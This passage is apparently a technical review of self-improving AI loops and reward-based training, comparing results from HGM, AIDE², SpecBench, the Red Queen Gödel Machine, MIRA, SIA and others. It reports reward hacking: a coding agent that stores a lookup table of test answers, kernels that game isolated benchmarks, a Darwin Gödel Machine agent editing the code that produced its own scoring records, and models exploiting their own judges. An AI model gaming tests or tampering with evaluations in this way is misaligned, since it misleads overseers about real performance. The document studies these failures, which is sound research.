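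CMP(a) = E[highest U(a′) among all a′ in the clade of a]

where U is the share of test tasks that an agent passes. Wang and colleagues prove that a loop that knew these values exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine under simplified conditions. Only the final agent's score may matter, earlier tests must not affect later ones, every modification must cost the same, and proofs must cost nothing.

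A real loop has to estimate CMP before the search ends. HGM pools all the tests that the clade has taken so far:

estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes six of its ten tests, but its two children pass only three of ten each. Agent B passes four of ten, and its children pass seven and six. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) has passed 12 of 30 tests, or 40%, while B's has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. HGM would therefore usually modify B rather than A.

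It makes the choice by Thompson sampling, a method that turns uncertainty into occasional exploration. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ × [1 + passes], τ × [1 + failures])

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred near the clade's pass rate and gets narrower as tests accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choices less exploratory towards the end. If A and B were the only candidates, HGM would choose B about 90% of the time at the start. With half the budget left and the same test results, it would choose B about 96% of the time.

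A pooled average can undervalue a clade with one excellent member and many poor ones. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. Suppose a clade has one agent that passes 80% of its tests and four that pass 30%. With ten tests each, the pooled rate is 40%. If the best agent takes 60 tests and the others still take ten each, the rate rises to 60%.

HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a weak new agent after a few failures. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

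### How well the clade score worked

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. For each agent in a finished search, they found the highest pass rate among its descendants and checked how well the method's selection score matched that rate. They calculated HGM's score without the branch that contained the best descendant, because the score would otherwise have included the result it was being compared with.

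The table shows the correlations on Polyglot and on SWE-Verified-60, a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. In the weighted correlations, agents count more if their selection scores are based on more tests.

| Test set and weighting | HGM's score | DGM's score | SICA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Verified-60, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
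| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

HGM's score had the highest correlation with descendants' success in every row, but on SWE-Verified-60 its lead over SICA fell from 0.334 to 0.068 without the weighting. The other methods' correlations were all positive, so an agent's own score was some guide to its descendants' success.

HGM's advantage comes partly from using later information. It scores an agent using test results from that agent's descendants, while the rival methods use only the agent's own results. A new agent has no descendants, so HGM can score it only on its own results and offers no better way to recognise which new agents will have good descendants.

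The differences in final performance were small. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of SWE-Verified-60, HGM reached 56.7% (34 tasks), DGM 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). Chance alone gives a score on 60 tasks a standard error of about six percentage points. SICA's run also ended early, after 360 of the planned 800 tests, because its prompts outgrew the model's memory. HGM had a much larger advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours to DGM's 1,231, partly because it could run modifications and tests in parallel.

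A longer HGM run gives better evidence of real improvement. After 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1% of the 207 tasks that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, a difference of 11 tasks.

Clade metaproductivity is a longer-term measure than an agent's own score, but both use the same benchmark. HGM can therefore correct for judging an agent too early, but not for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. If an agent's descendants all exploited the same flaw in the benchmark, its clade would still score highly.

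### Public scores and private grades in AIDE²

In AIDE², the research agent works from public scores, but a hidden grade on private data determines whether the loop keeps that agent. Across three runs, Srikanth and colleagues found that about a quarter of the graded rewrites the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores. A loop that accepted rewrites based on public scores would have kept them.

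In the main run, the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The number of acceptances is by itself weak evidence of a sustained trend, although Srikanth and colleagues treat the repeated acceptances as evidence of one. If all 100 agents in a run were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, a new grade would still beat every earlier one about four times on average. It would happen seven or more times in roughly one run in ten.

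The gains are also small enough that luck may have contributed. Each accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between repeated runs. They warn that a single lucky acceptance can derail the rest of the search.

Tests outside the selection process are more convincing. The table compares the original agent, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the engineers' agent on four benchmarks. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a row.

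| Benchmark | Original | Step 47 | Step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The original agent's weather result varied greatly between its three attempts, but it trailed on the other benchmarks by much more than the reported errors. Luck in the selection grades cannot explain these gains over the original agent. Most of the gains had appeared by step 47, and only the contest score rose clearly after that. The later accepted changes may therefore have added less general ability than the rising grade suggests.

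Another reason to be cautious about the grade is that the private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if a single one did. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues fairly present the patch as an agent repairing an evaluation instead of exploiting it, but part of the increase in the grade may come from the repair. The patch also shows that an agent's code could affect how the private script ran.

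### Is the improved agent a better improver?

A loop could speed up its own progress if it produced agents that were better at running it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the step-47 agent run the outer loop and comparing it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Both began by rewriting the same step-47 agent, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to show that it is faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

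This experiment was their most direct test of a delayed outcome because it measures what happens when an agent shapes its successors, whereas the private grades and the four outside benchmarks measure how well an agent does research tasks now. It also takes much more computation, since each observation requires a whole run of the loop. A developer selecting agents by this measure could therefore test very few candidates.

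### Less reward hacking, on one measure

AIDE² did not select against reward hacking, but Srikanth and colleagues measured it in the agents' kernels, which are small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it seemed at least 2% faster when tested alone but crashed or lost more than half of that speed-up in a real training program.

The rate fell from 55% for the original agent (about 21 of 38 pairs of kernel and training program) to 39% at step 47 (about 15) and 32% at step 85 (about 12). The engineers' agent also had a rate of 39%. If the pairs were independent, the fall of 23 percentage points would be about twice its standard error. But many pairs are related, and the three agents from the loop all come from a single run, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

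The measure also covers more than deliberate cheating, since a kernel written in good faith may do well on the isolated test but badly elsewhere. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer apparent speed-ups.

### Hacking in long coding tasks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found much more worrying results when agents had to build whole programs. They set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. The written instructions covered everything in the hidden tests. The reward hacking gap is

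gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew with program size, increasing at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had large gaps and some large ones did not.

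The most extreme case was a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same search, the agent had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it selected on visible scores. Under a blended objective that treats the hidden score as the outcome, the compiler would score higher than the table only if the outcome weight w were above about 0.51. With equal weights, the table would still score higher by a very small margin.

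Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not use columns that the code for joining tables had created. Zhao and colleagues count this kind of failure as reward hacking, though it could equally be called incomplete engineering. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

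More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points, but increased it on the C compiler by 25 points. Better tests can show an agent what it has missed, but they don't help much if the agent can't build a program that passes them all.

### Evaluators that improve along with the agents

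A fixed test can also become too easy to be useful as the agents improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends HGM so that the loop improves its evaluators as well as its agents. This lets the loop work on tasks such as writing research papers, where no automatic test exists and an AI reviewer has to provide the score.

If the evaluator could change freely, it might become more lenient, and a rising score would not show that the agents had improved. Iacob and colleagues therefore divide the search into periods. Within each period, a single fixed evaluator scores all the agents. At the end, the system compares rival evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples that people or objective tests have already judged. If a rival wins, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

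The anchor limits how much worse the evaluator can get. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor, then

accuracy of the new evaluator ≥ accuracy of the old one − 2η

With η = 0.05, for example, a replacement could be at most ten percentage points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. These losses can't accumulate as long as the system keeps its old measurements, because each new evaluator must exceed the measured accuracy of the previous one.

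A fixed evaluator can be a problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 papers that the AI writer produced for validation, although its accuracy on human papers was only 78.2%. With the full method, which changes the reviewer, the reviewer's accuracy was 95.0%, with a margin of error of about ten points. That reviewer still accepted about 90% of the AI writer's papers, so changing the reviewer did not stop the writer from getting very high scores.

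In a separate run, Iacob and colleagues found that an AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators. Also, equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, and nobody had checked whether they were.

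A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the resulting writers, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator version. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, so the writers had not just learned what one reviewer accepts. But no human read the papers, and AI reviewers may share the same weaknesses.

The gains are modest on tasks with more objective checks. On a set of 28 difficult software tasks, the new method solved 82.1% and the fixed-evaluator version solved 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On mathematical proofs, the new method's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, the averages were 4.03 for the agent and 4.08 for the human-designed system. The human-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

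In a blog post about the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe their results as early and based on short runs. They also note that the anchor limits the evaluator to what the existing examples can measure. This limit is serious for delayed outcomes, because an anchor of past decisions on papers can keep a reviewer close to human judgement but can't show whether a paper will be useful in five years.

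### Why the results differ

Reward hacking fell in AIDE², but SpecBench found it widespread, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that broke its own check. All four SpecBench researchers also worked on AIDE², so a difference between research groups is unlikely to explain why the AIDE² and SpecBench results differ.

The most plausible explanation is that the systems select different things. The searches in SpecBench select *programs* by their visible scores, so a lookup table can win. AIDE² selects *agents* by how well their programs do on private data. An agent that tended to write lookup tables would score well on the public tests but poorly on the private data, and the outer loop would reject it. Repeated selection should therefore favour agents whose programs also work on tests they can't see. If so, the results are compatible, since SpecBench describes a problem inside the inner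 loop and AIDE² suggests that an outer loop can reduce it. Even the final agent still reward hacked in almost a third of cases.

A simpler possible explanation is that a reminder in the prompts might alone have lowered the rate. Every request for code from the final AIDE² agent to its language model includes a reminder that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Adding the same sentence to the original agent's requests would be an inexpensive test. Another change, a rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores, is an unlikely cause because it never changed which solution the agent submitted when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on past runs.

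The length of the code may matter too. A kernel is a short piece of code, while the largest SpecBench task has a reference solution of about 110,000 lines. The AIDE² results don't show that its agents would hack less on programs of that size, where SpecBench found the largest gaps.

The tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine had a different cause, and private data would not have prevented it. The agent could edit the code that produced the records used to score it, and the score depended on one narrow signal from three tasks. The patch in AIDE² shows that private grading can have a similar vulnerability. Both the scoring code and the records it reads need to be inaccessible to the agents.

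The direct way to test the main explanation would be to run two versions of AIDE², one that accepts rewrites based on public scores and one that uses private grades, and measure reward hacking on the same kernels. Each version would need several runs because the number of accepted rewrites has varied from two to seven under identical rules.

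## Experiments with loops that train model weights

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights rather than the code around it, and it uses the reward at every update. A few hundred updates can make the model's behaviour very different from the behaviour used to check the reward.

### Learned rewards and self-made rewards

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in their 2022 study of learned reward models. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, and then trained a language model to score well on a proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, their fitted curve for the gain in gold reward was

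d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. On this curve, a model that has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak has lost the entire gain.

Developers can retrain the reward model on the language model's newer outputs, but someone has to supply new judgements each time. Self-rewarding training removes this need by using the model as its own judge. The model writes several answers, grades them and trains on the ones it grades highest, so the reward changes every round along with the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe loops of this kind in which the model learned to exploit its own judge, and others in which the verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy did not improve. One proposed remedy is to train the verifier too, but they regard it as an open question whether this solves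 the problem or only moves it elsewhere.

They also report a different weakness in companies that run many rounds of preference training. The models can keep what they learned in earlier rounds without the process building up any knowledge of how to run the next one.

A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers can earn full reward by giving the same answer regardless of the question. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues (2025) observed this after prolonged training, when their models learned to give a fixed template answer to every prompt.

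### A correct reward and a collapsing score

An unreliable reward could explain all of these failures. Lin's own experiments are more surprising because the reward directly checked the result. Lin used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, to train Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The measure of success was pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, so the loop rewarded the same thing it measured.

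In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates and fell to nearly zero by update 200. An outer loop that evaluated this training plan after 50 updates would have scored it highly, and full-length training would then have wrecked the model's performance. The rewarded score itself collapsed, so a better proxy would not have helped. As with short-horizon bias in choosing learning rates, the early score poorly predicted the later one.

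Lin, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared giving partial credit for the share of tests a program passes with rewarding only complete success. Partial credit did better early in training, but its advantage usually disappeared as training continued.

Lin argues that the collapse happens because continued training narrows the model around brittle habits that once earned reward and erodes its broader programming ability. The main experiments tracked only pass@1 during training, so they don't test this directly. The update rule may also be a cause. Small enough steps along the exact gradient of expected reward would raise that reward, so a drop on the same kind of problem suggests that the gradient estimates are noisy or the steps are too large.

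Penalties for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse, although a related penalty had worked well against wrong proxies in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. Over three successive runs of 50 updates, training ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged model left by the previous run.

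However, the individual scores are very noisy. After the run without a penalty that ended at 6%, the next run started at 63%. If the second run began with the first one's final weights, as Lin's description implies, most of that jump must be due to chance or a different mix of problems.

Lin restarted training for 20 updates from three points in the long training run. The restarts from updates 50, 100 and 150 ended at 81%, 77% and 0%, which Lin takes as evidence that the choice of starting model matters a great deal. But their average pass@1 over the 20 updates was 27%, 31% and 24%, so they differed much less on average than in their final scores.

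### Where to put the control

Lin then tested three ways to prevent the decline, using chains of ten campaigns with up to 20 updates each. Each campaign continued from a model the previous one had produced.

The first method, CARE, acts between campaigns. It compares a campaign's final score with its peak, carries the peak model forward, and shortens or repeats the next campaign if the score fell far below the peak. The second, early stopping, limits how long a campaign runs. It also carries the peak model forward, and it allows the next campaign three more updates than the last one took to reach its peak, with a minimum of eight. The third replaces REINFORCE with GRPO, an update rule that scores each answer relative to the average for other answers to the same problem.

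The table shows the average pass@1 (%) at the end of the chain, with 95% intervals where Lin reports them. A seed is one repeat of the whole chain with different random choices.

| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9 (2.1 to 9.5; 5 seeds) | 11.8 (5.2 to 18.3; 5 seeds) |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5 (6.3 to 12.7; 5 seeds) | 13.8 (2.8 to 27.3; 5 seeds) |
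| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 (5 seeds) | 22.2 (14.1 to 28.0; 3 seeds) |
| GRPO alone | 6.8 (4 or 5 seeds) | 20.7 (15.7 to 25.1; 5 seeds) |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7 (4 or 5 seeds) | 20.4 (10.9 to 28.6; 5 seeds) |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0 (0.0 to 28.1; 3 seeds) |

Lin concludes that control between campaigns helps the smaller model, while early stopping or a better update rule helps the larger one. The evidence for the first claim is thin. CARE beat plain REINFORCE on four of five seeds, but nearly all of the gain came from two of them, where the differences were 11.1 and 10.2 points. The other three differences were 1.7, 1.7 and −1.6. Lin's bootstrap interval for the average difference excludes zero (0.4 to 8.9 points), but a standard t-interval, which allows more for the small number of seeds, includes it (about −2.4 to 11.7).

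On the larger model, CARE seemed to lead plain REINFORCE by 14.1 points with three seeds, but two more seeds cut the lead to about 2. The early-stopping result also comes from three seeds and may be unreliable for the same reason, so GRPO's gain is better supported at this size. GRPO is also the simplest of the three to adopt, because it needs no extra rules about when to stop or what to keep.

GRPO did not prevent scores from falling within a campaign. The average drop from a campaign's peak to its end was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Some of this drop would appear even without a collapse, since the peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy scores. The methods differed mainly in what carried over to later campaigns. With REINFORCE, the final campaign ended at 11.8% on average, below the 16.6% average for all campaigns. With GRPO, the two figures were almost the same, at 20.7%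 and 20.4%.

Combining GRPO with early stopping beat GRPO alone on two of three seeds, by 2.7 and 3.7 points, but the chain on the third seed finished at zero. The two should work well together if GRPO passes on more progress and early stopping avoids late falls. On the third seed, the first nine campaigns had acceptable results and showed no sign of the collapse, with the eighth and ninth ending at 33 to 34%. The tenth reached 35% before falling to zero.

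A developer could save every version and return to the best one to avoid ending with a ruined model, but it is less clear that the best version is a good starting point for further training. In a single ten-campaign chain of the larger model, always continuing from the best version gave a final score of 25.9%. In an earlier three-campaign experiment on Python problems, the same approach ended at 0.4% over three seeds, compared with 24.2% for continuing from the last version. The winner's curse may be part of the reason.

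The measured damage from training also depends on the test. On one held-out set, the larger model scored 25.0% before training and 12.3% after five REINFORCE campaigns, while an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7%. On another set of Python problems, what appear to be the same trained models scored 41.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model 34.2%. Lin warns against comparing scores between the two sets, but the ranking also changes, with the trained models below the 32-billion-parameter model on the first set and above it on the second. How much lasting ability the models lose is therefore much less certain than the sharp falls in rewarded score, which recur across many chains. A single short run of a different model, Gemma-3-4B, also rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0%.

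### Training a model to write training plans

Lin's loops train one model directly. In *ai-trains-ai*, released in July 2026, the developer Danau5tin used reinforcement learning to train an agent that trains other models with reinforcement learning. The agent learns to write a training policy, which makes it unusually similar to the software company's outer agent from the start of this reference.

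The outer agent is a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters. It receives a task description and writes a complete plan for teaching the task to a small model, including the training data, the reward rules and the settings. It also chooses a starting model with either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. If the plan passes a validity check, the system trains the small model and tests it on hidden questions. The result becomes part of the outer agent's reward. The full run of 54 outer steps used about 1,750 inner training jobs, according to Danau5tin, in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*.

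A later essay on the project, *AI Trains AI*, gives the reward's weights:

R = 0.35 × validation efficiency + 0.60 × training result + 0.05 × speed

The training result combines the small model's final score with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models. If the training result counts as the outcome, the reward is a blended objective with an outcome weight w of 0.60. Assuming each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a plan that passes the check immediately and trains quickly can earn up to 0.40 even if the small model learns nothing.

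The outer agent first improved at the easier part of its task. It produced fewer invalid plans and more jobs ran to completion, but the small models did not noticeably improve at first. In the second half of the run, a measure of job quality rose from roughly 0.30 to 0.41, and the small models' scores rose from about 0.04 to between 0.22 and 0.48. Total reward climbed from near zero to a peak of 0.627 at step 50 and ended at 0.549. Job quality had a weight of 0.60, so its rise would add only about 0.07 to the reward, and most of the climb came from getting more plans to run.

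This order is reasonable, since nothing can be learned from a plan that doesn't run. But someone watching only the total reward would have seen strong progress well before the agent produced better models.

The share of jobs that the agent started from the larger model also rose, from 42% to 95%, and the share of its plans that adjusted the detailed training settings rose from 21% to about 78%. Choosing the larger model required little insight, because the agent could look up both models' scores before training. Danau5tin did not test which of the new settings helped.

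Danau5tin kept one kind of task, incident triage, out of training to test whether the skill carried over to it. The agent's average score on this task rose from 0.399 before training to 0.438 and then to 0.545 at step 34, before falling to 0.492 at step 54. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the final decline may be due to chance. The scores are averages of the reward, so part of the gain may come from the agent submitting valid plans more reliably.

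Danau5tin published the step-34 version because it had the best triage score. That is a sensible choice, but the score of 0.545 is probably a slight overestimate because of the winner's curse.

An earlier run had an error in its reward that the reward curve did not reveal. One part of the reward, with a weight of 0.4, was supposed to detect whether the small model had used its tools, but it looked for each tool's name in the wrong place in the data and never registered a use. The software tests missed the error because they used data in a different format. Total reward still rose because the agent could improve on the other parts. After finding the error, Danau5tin discarded the trained versions, redesigned the tasks and started again.

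No one had gamed the detector, and the rising curve did not look suspicious. Plotting each part of the reward separately would have quickly exposed the fault, because one line would have stayed at zero.

### Learning what to investigate next

Delayed outcomes are a harder problem for a research agent, because a failed experiment may rule out a bad idea and make a later success possible, while a quick gain may not lead to further progress. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to take these later consequences into account.

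In MIRA, an outer model reads a selection of the research record and either writes an order for the next investigation or stops. A fresh inner agent carries out the order and adds its results to the record. The training method, MIRA-AC, trains only the outer model's decisions, although the inner agent's work may involve many more steps.

During research, the environment gives a quick proxy score after each investigation. The reward for decision t is the increase in the best score so far:

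rₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁

where Bₜ is the best proxy score after that decision. Summing these rewards from decision t to the final decision T gives the remaining return:

Gₜ = B_T − Bₜ₋₁

Suppose the best score so far is 0.4. The first investigation fails, scoring 0.3, and the second reaches 0.7. The immediate rewards are 0 and 0.3, but the remaining return is 0.3 at both decisions, so the failed investigation can share the credit for the later improvement. The model also learns to forecast the remaining return from the record, and this forecast works like a surrogate index. Training then favours decisions that lead to more progress than forecast.

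The results above concern the proxy. Samanta and colleagues also judged the trained models on a separate "gold" evaluation, which the agent could not see while it worked. For comparison, they trained other versions on a yes-or-no signal from the gold evaluation. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100 or, for network design, the number of wins in 100 comparisons with the untrained system.

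| Research task | Untrained | MIRA-AC trained on gold success | MIRA-AC trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas that fit data | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Discovering physical laws | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Improving small neural networks | – | 49 | 58 |
| Finding causal links (BNLearn) | 76 | 56 | 48 |

Proxy training improved the gold results on the first three tasks but lowered them from 76 to 48 on BNLearn. If the tasks were independent, that drop would be about four standard errors, while none of the gains from proxy training would reach two. The drop is therefore the clearest effect of proxy training in the table.

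A bad proxy is unlikely to explain the drop, because training on gold success also lowered the BNLearn result, to 56, and three other training methods that used the same proxy solved 63, 76 and 84 BNLearn tasks. The best of the three used separate models for forecasting and making decisions, whereas MIRA-AC uses one model for both. How a system learns from a proxy can evidently matter more than whether it trains on the proxy or the gold signal, at least when the two are reasonably well aligned.

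Samanta and colleagues' most encouraging result comes from a single model trained on the proxies for the first three tasks together. It solved 63 of the formula tasks and won 55 of the network comparisons. It also solved 84 BNLearn tasks without being trained to make decisions there, although its training in forecasting had included BNLearn data. This result supports training on varied tasks, but it comes from one training run, and the gain on BNLearn from 76 to 84 is small enough to be partly luck.

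An AI judge that compared 400 pairs of research records found that the agent kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea in 18.8% of records after training on quick gains, down from 33.5%. Such training might have been expected to have the opposite effect, by encouraging small adjustments to whatever scored well last. The drop may be because training rewarded progress over a whole episode instead of after each step, but the comparison can't establish that. The agent's bolder approach sometimes hurt its results on network design, where patient refinement would have been better.

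The experiment does not show what would happen with a seriously misleading proxy. Samanta and colleagues mention one warning sign: a more complicated formula can fit the proxy data better but predict new cases worse. The gold score was also available as soon as an episode ended, and the researchers have not tested investigations that last hours or days.

### Two optimisers and one verifier

The remaining option is to change the code and the weights in the same loop. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) built such a system around a 120-billion-parameter language model. After each attempt at a task, a feedback agent reads the full log and chooses whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights. A fixed verifier scores the results of both kinds of change.

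On all three reported tasks, the feedback agent changed the harness first and trained the weights once progress stalled. Accuracy at matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with harness changes and to 70.1% after weight training. The running time of a piece of graphics-chip code fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after weight training. The score for cleaning up gene-activity data rose from 0.241 to 0.289. The comparison does not show how well harness changes alone would have done with the same total computing power.

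Hebbar and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates its own version of Goodhart's law. The harness search looks for code that scores well with the current model, while weight training adapts the model to the current harness. Each process changes the conditions under which the other learns, and neither has a record of the other's changes. They may settle on a harness and weights that together score well on the verifier but fail if someone alters either one.

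For example, suppose a verifier checks only the last line of an answer. A harness change might add a guessed last line whenever the model fails to finish, which raises the score a little. If those guesses are often correct, weight training could then favour unfinished answers. The harness change would look like a minor repair and the weight change like ordinary learning, but together they would produce a system that guesses instead of solving the problem.

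This is an argument about what could happen, and Hebbar and colleagues did not test for it. Their legal task does give some grounds for concern. They describe its 913 test cases as held out, but during weight training the system calculated the reward by running the model's programs on those same cases. The 70.1% is therefore the accuracy on cases that the loop optimised for, and accuracy on new cases could be lower.

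The gene-activity result is ambiguous in a different way. The first round of weight training added two lines of code that round the estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers. Hebbar and colleagues see this as biological knowledge that the harness search had missed, since real counts are whole numbers. But the rounding may just suit the scoring formula. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing whether biologists can draw better conclusions from the rounded data.

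Developers could look for joint exploitation by testing the final weights with an earlier harness, and the final harness with the original weights. A drop in performance on either test would not prove exploitation, because parts that developed together often work best together. A large drop when the final weights and final harness are tested together on new cases would be stronger evidence. For the legal task, this test would require only a new set of cases.

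## Experiments on how much weight the outcome should get

The agent in ai-trains-ai trained with its outcome weight fixed at 0.60, so we can't tell from its results whether 0.3 or 0.9 would have worked better. A few studies have varied the mix of step-by-step signals and the final result while holding the rest of the training fixed. In each, a single model learns from both kinds of feedback.

### Judging steps and judging results

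Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. A second model judged each step three times, giving +1 for progress and −1 for a mistake or no progress. The reward for a step was

R = O + λS

where S is the average of the three judgements, and O is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. The outcome weight is w = 1/(1 + λ), so the values they tried, λ = 1/4, 1 and 4, correspond to w = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

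Suppose an attempt fails, but two of the three judgements of one step are favourable. The step's reward is −0.92 at w = 0.8, −0.67 at 0.5 and +0.33 at 0.2. The judgements can give a step in a failed attempt a higher reward than a step in a successful one only when w is below 0.5.

| Outcome weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the trained model completed | 48.0% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Judge's accuracy on individual steps | 51.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% |
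| Judge's accuracy in predicting the final result | 62.5% | 62.4% | 60.2% |

The judge was also being trained, and the last two rows come from separate runs that varied the outcome weight only in the judge's reward. The judge received R for a favourable judgement and −R for an unfavourable one. With a lower outcome weight, its reward depended more on agreement among its own judgements, and it became better at assessing steps but slightly worse at predicting results.

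Lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the trained model's score by 6.1 points. The difference between 0.5 and 0.2 was about one task in a test set of 140, which is weak evidence that a weight below 0.5 does harm. These runs lasted only 100 training steps, half as many as the main ALFWorld run, so they might have been too short to show harm that develops slowly.

In another comparison, training on step judgements alone (w = 0) beat training on final results alone. The judge that scored the steps had learned partly from final results, so the w = 0 model still benefited from outcomes indirectly, much as with a surrogate index.

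*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a second ALFWorld experiment, which tested five fixed weightings of two signals. The first signal gives every step credit for the result of the whole attempt, and the second compares steps taken in the same situation by the rewards that followed. The success rate was 85.9% with the first signal alone, 84.6% with the second alone and 93.1% with equal weights. All three weightings that combined the signals did better than either signal alone.

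The paper's theory explains why a mixture can win. If the two signals estimate the same quantity with mean squared errors M₁ and M₂, and χ is the average product of their errors, the best weight on the first is

(M₂ − χ) / (M₁ + M₂ − 2χ)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With errors of 1 and 2 and χ = 0, this weight is 2/3, and the mixture's error is 0.67, lower than that of either signal. The best weight can also differ from step to step. A version that gave the second signal more weight when the model's response was unusually improbable reached 96.9%, while shuffling the same weights among the steps lowered success to 88.5%. But both signals come from the same final outcome, so this experiment concerns how to divide credit among steps, not how far to trust a proxy.

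### An intermediate weight in persuasion training

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a simulated person. A larger model played this person, who had a hidden personality and reasons to resist.

After each reply, the system put three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the simulated person, such as whether the persuader had understood its worries. The belief score B is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions. The proxy reward for each turn was half the change in B. Over a whole conversation these rewards add up to

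(final B − initial B) / 2

so the persuader couldn't earn more just by prolonging the conversation. The outcome reward was +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. An AI judge of the persuader's strategy added between −2 and +2.

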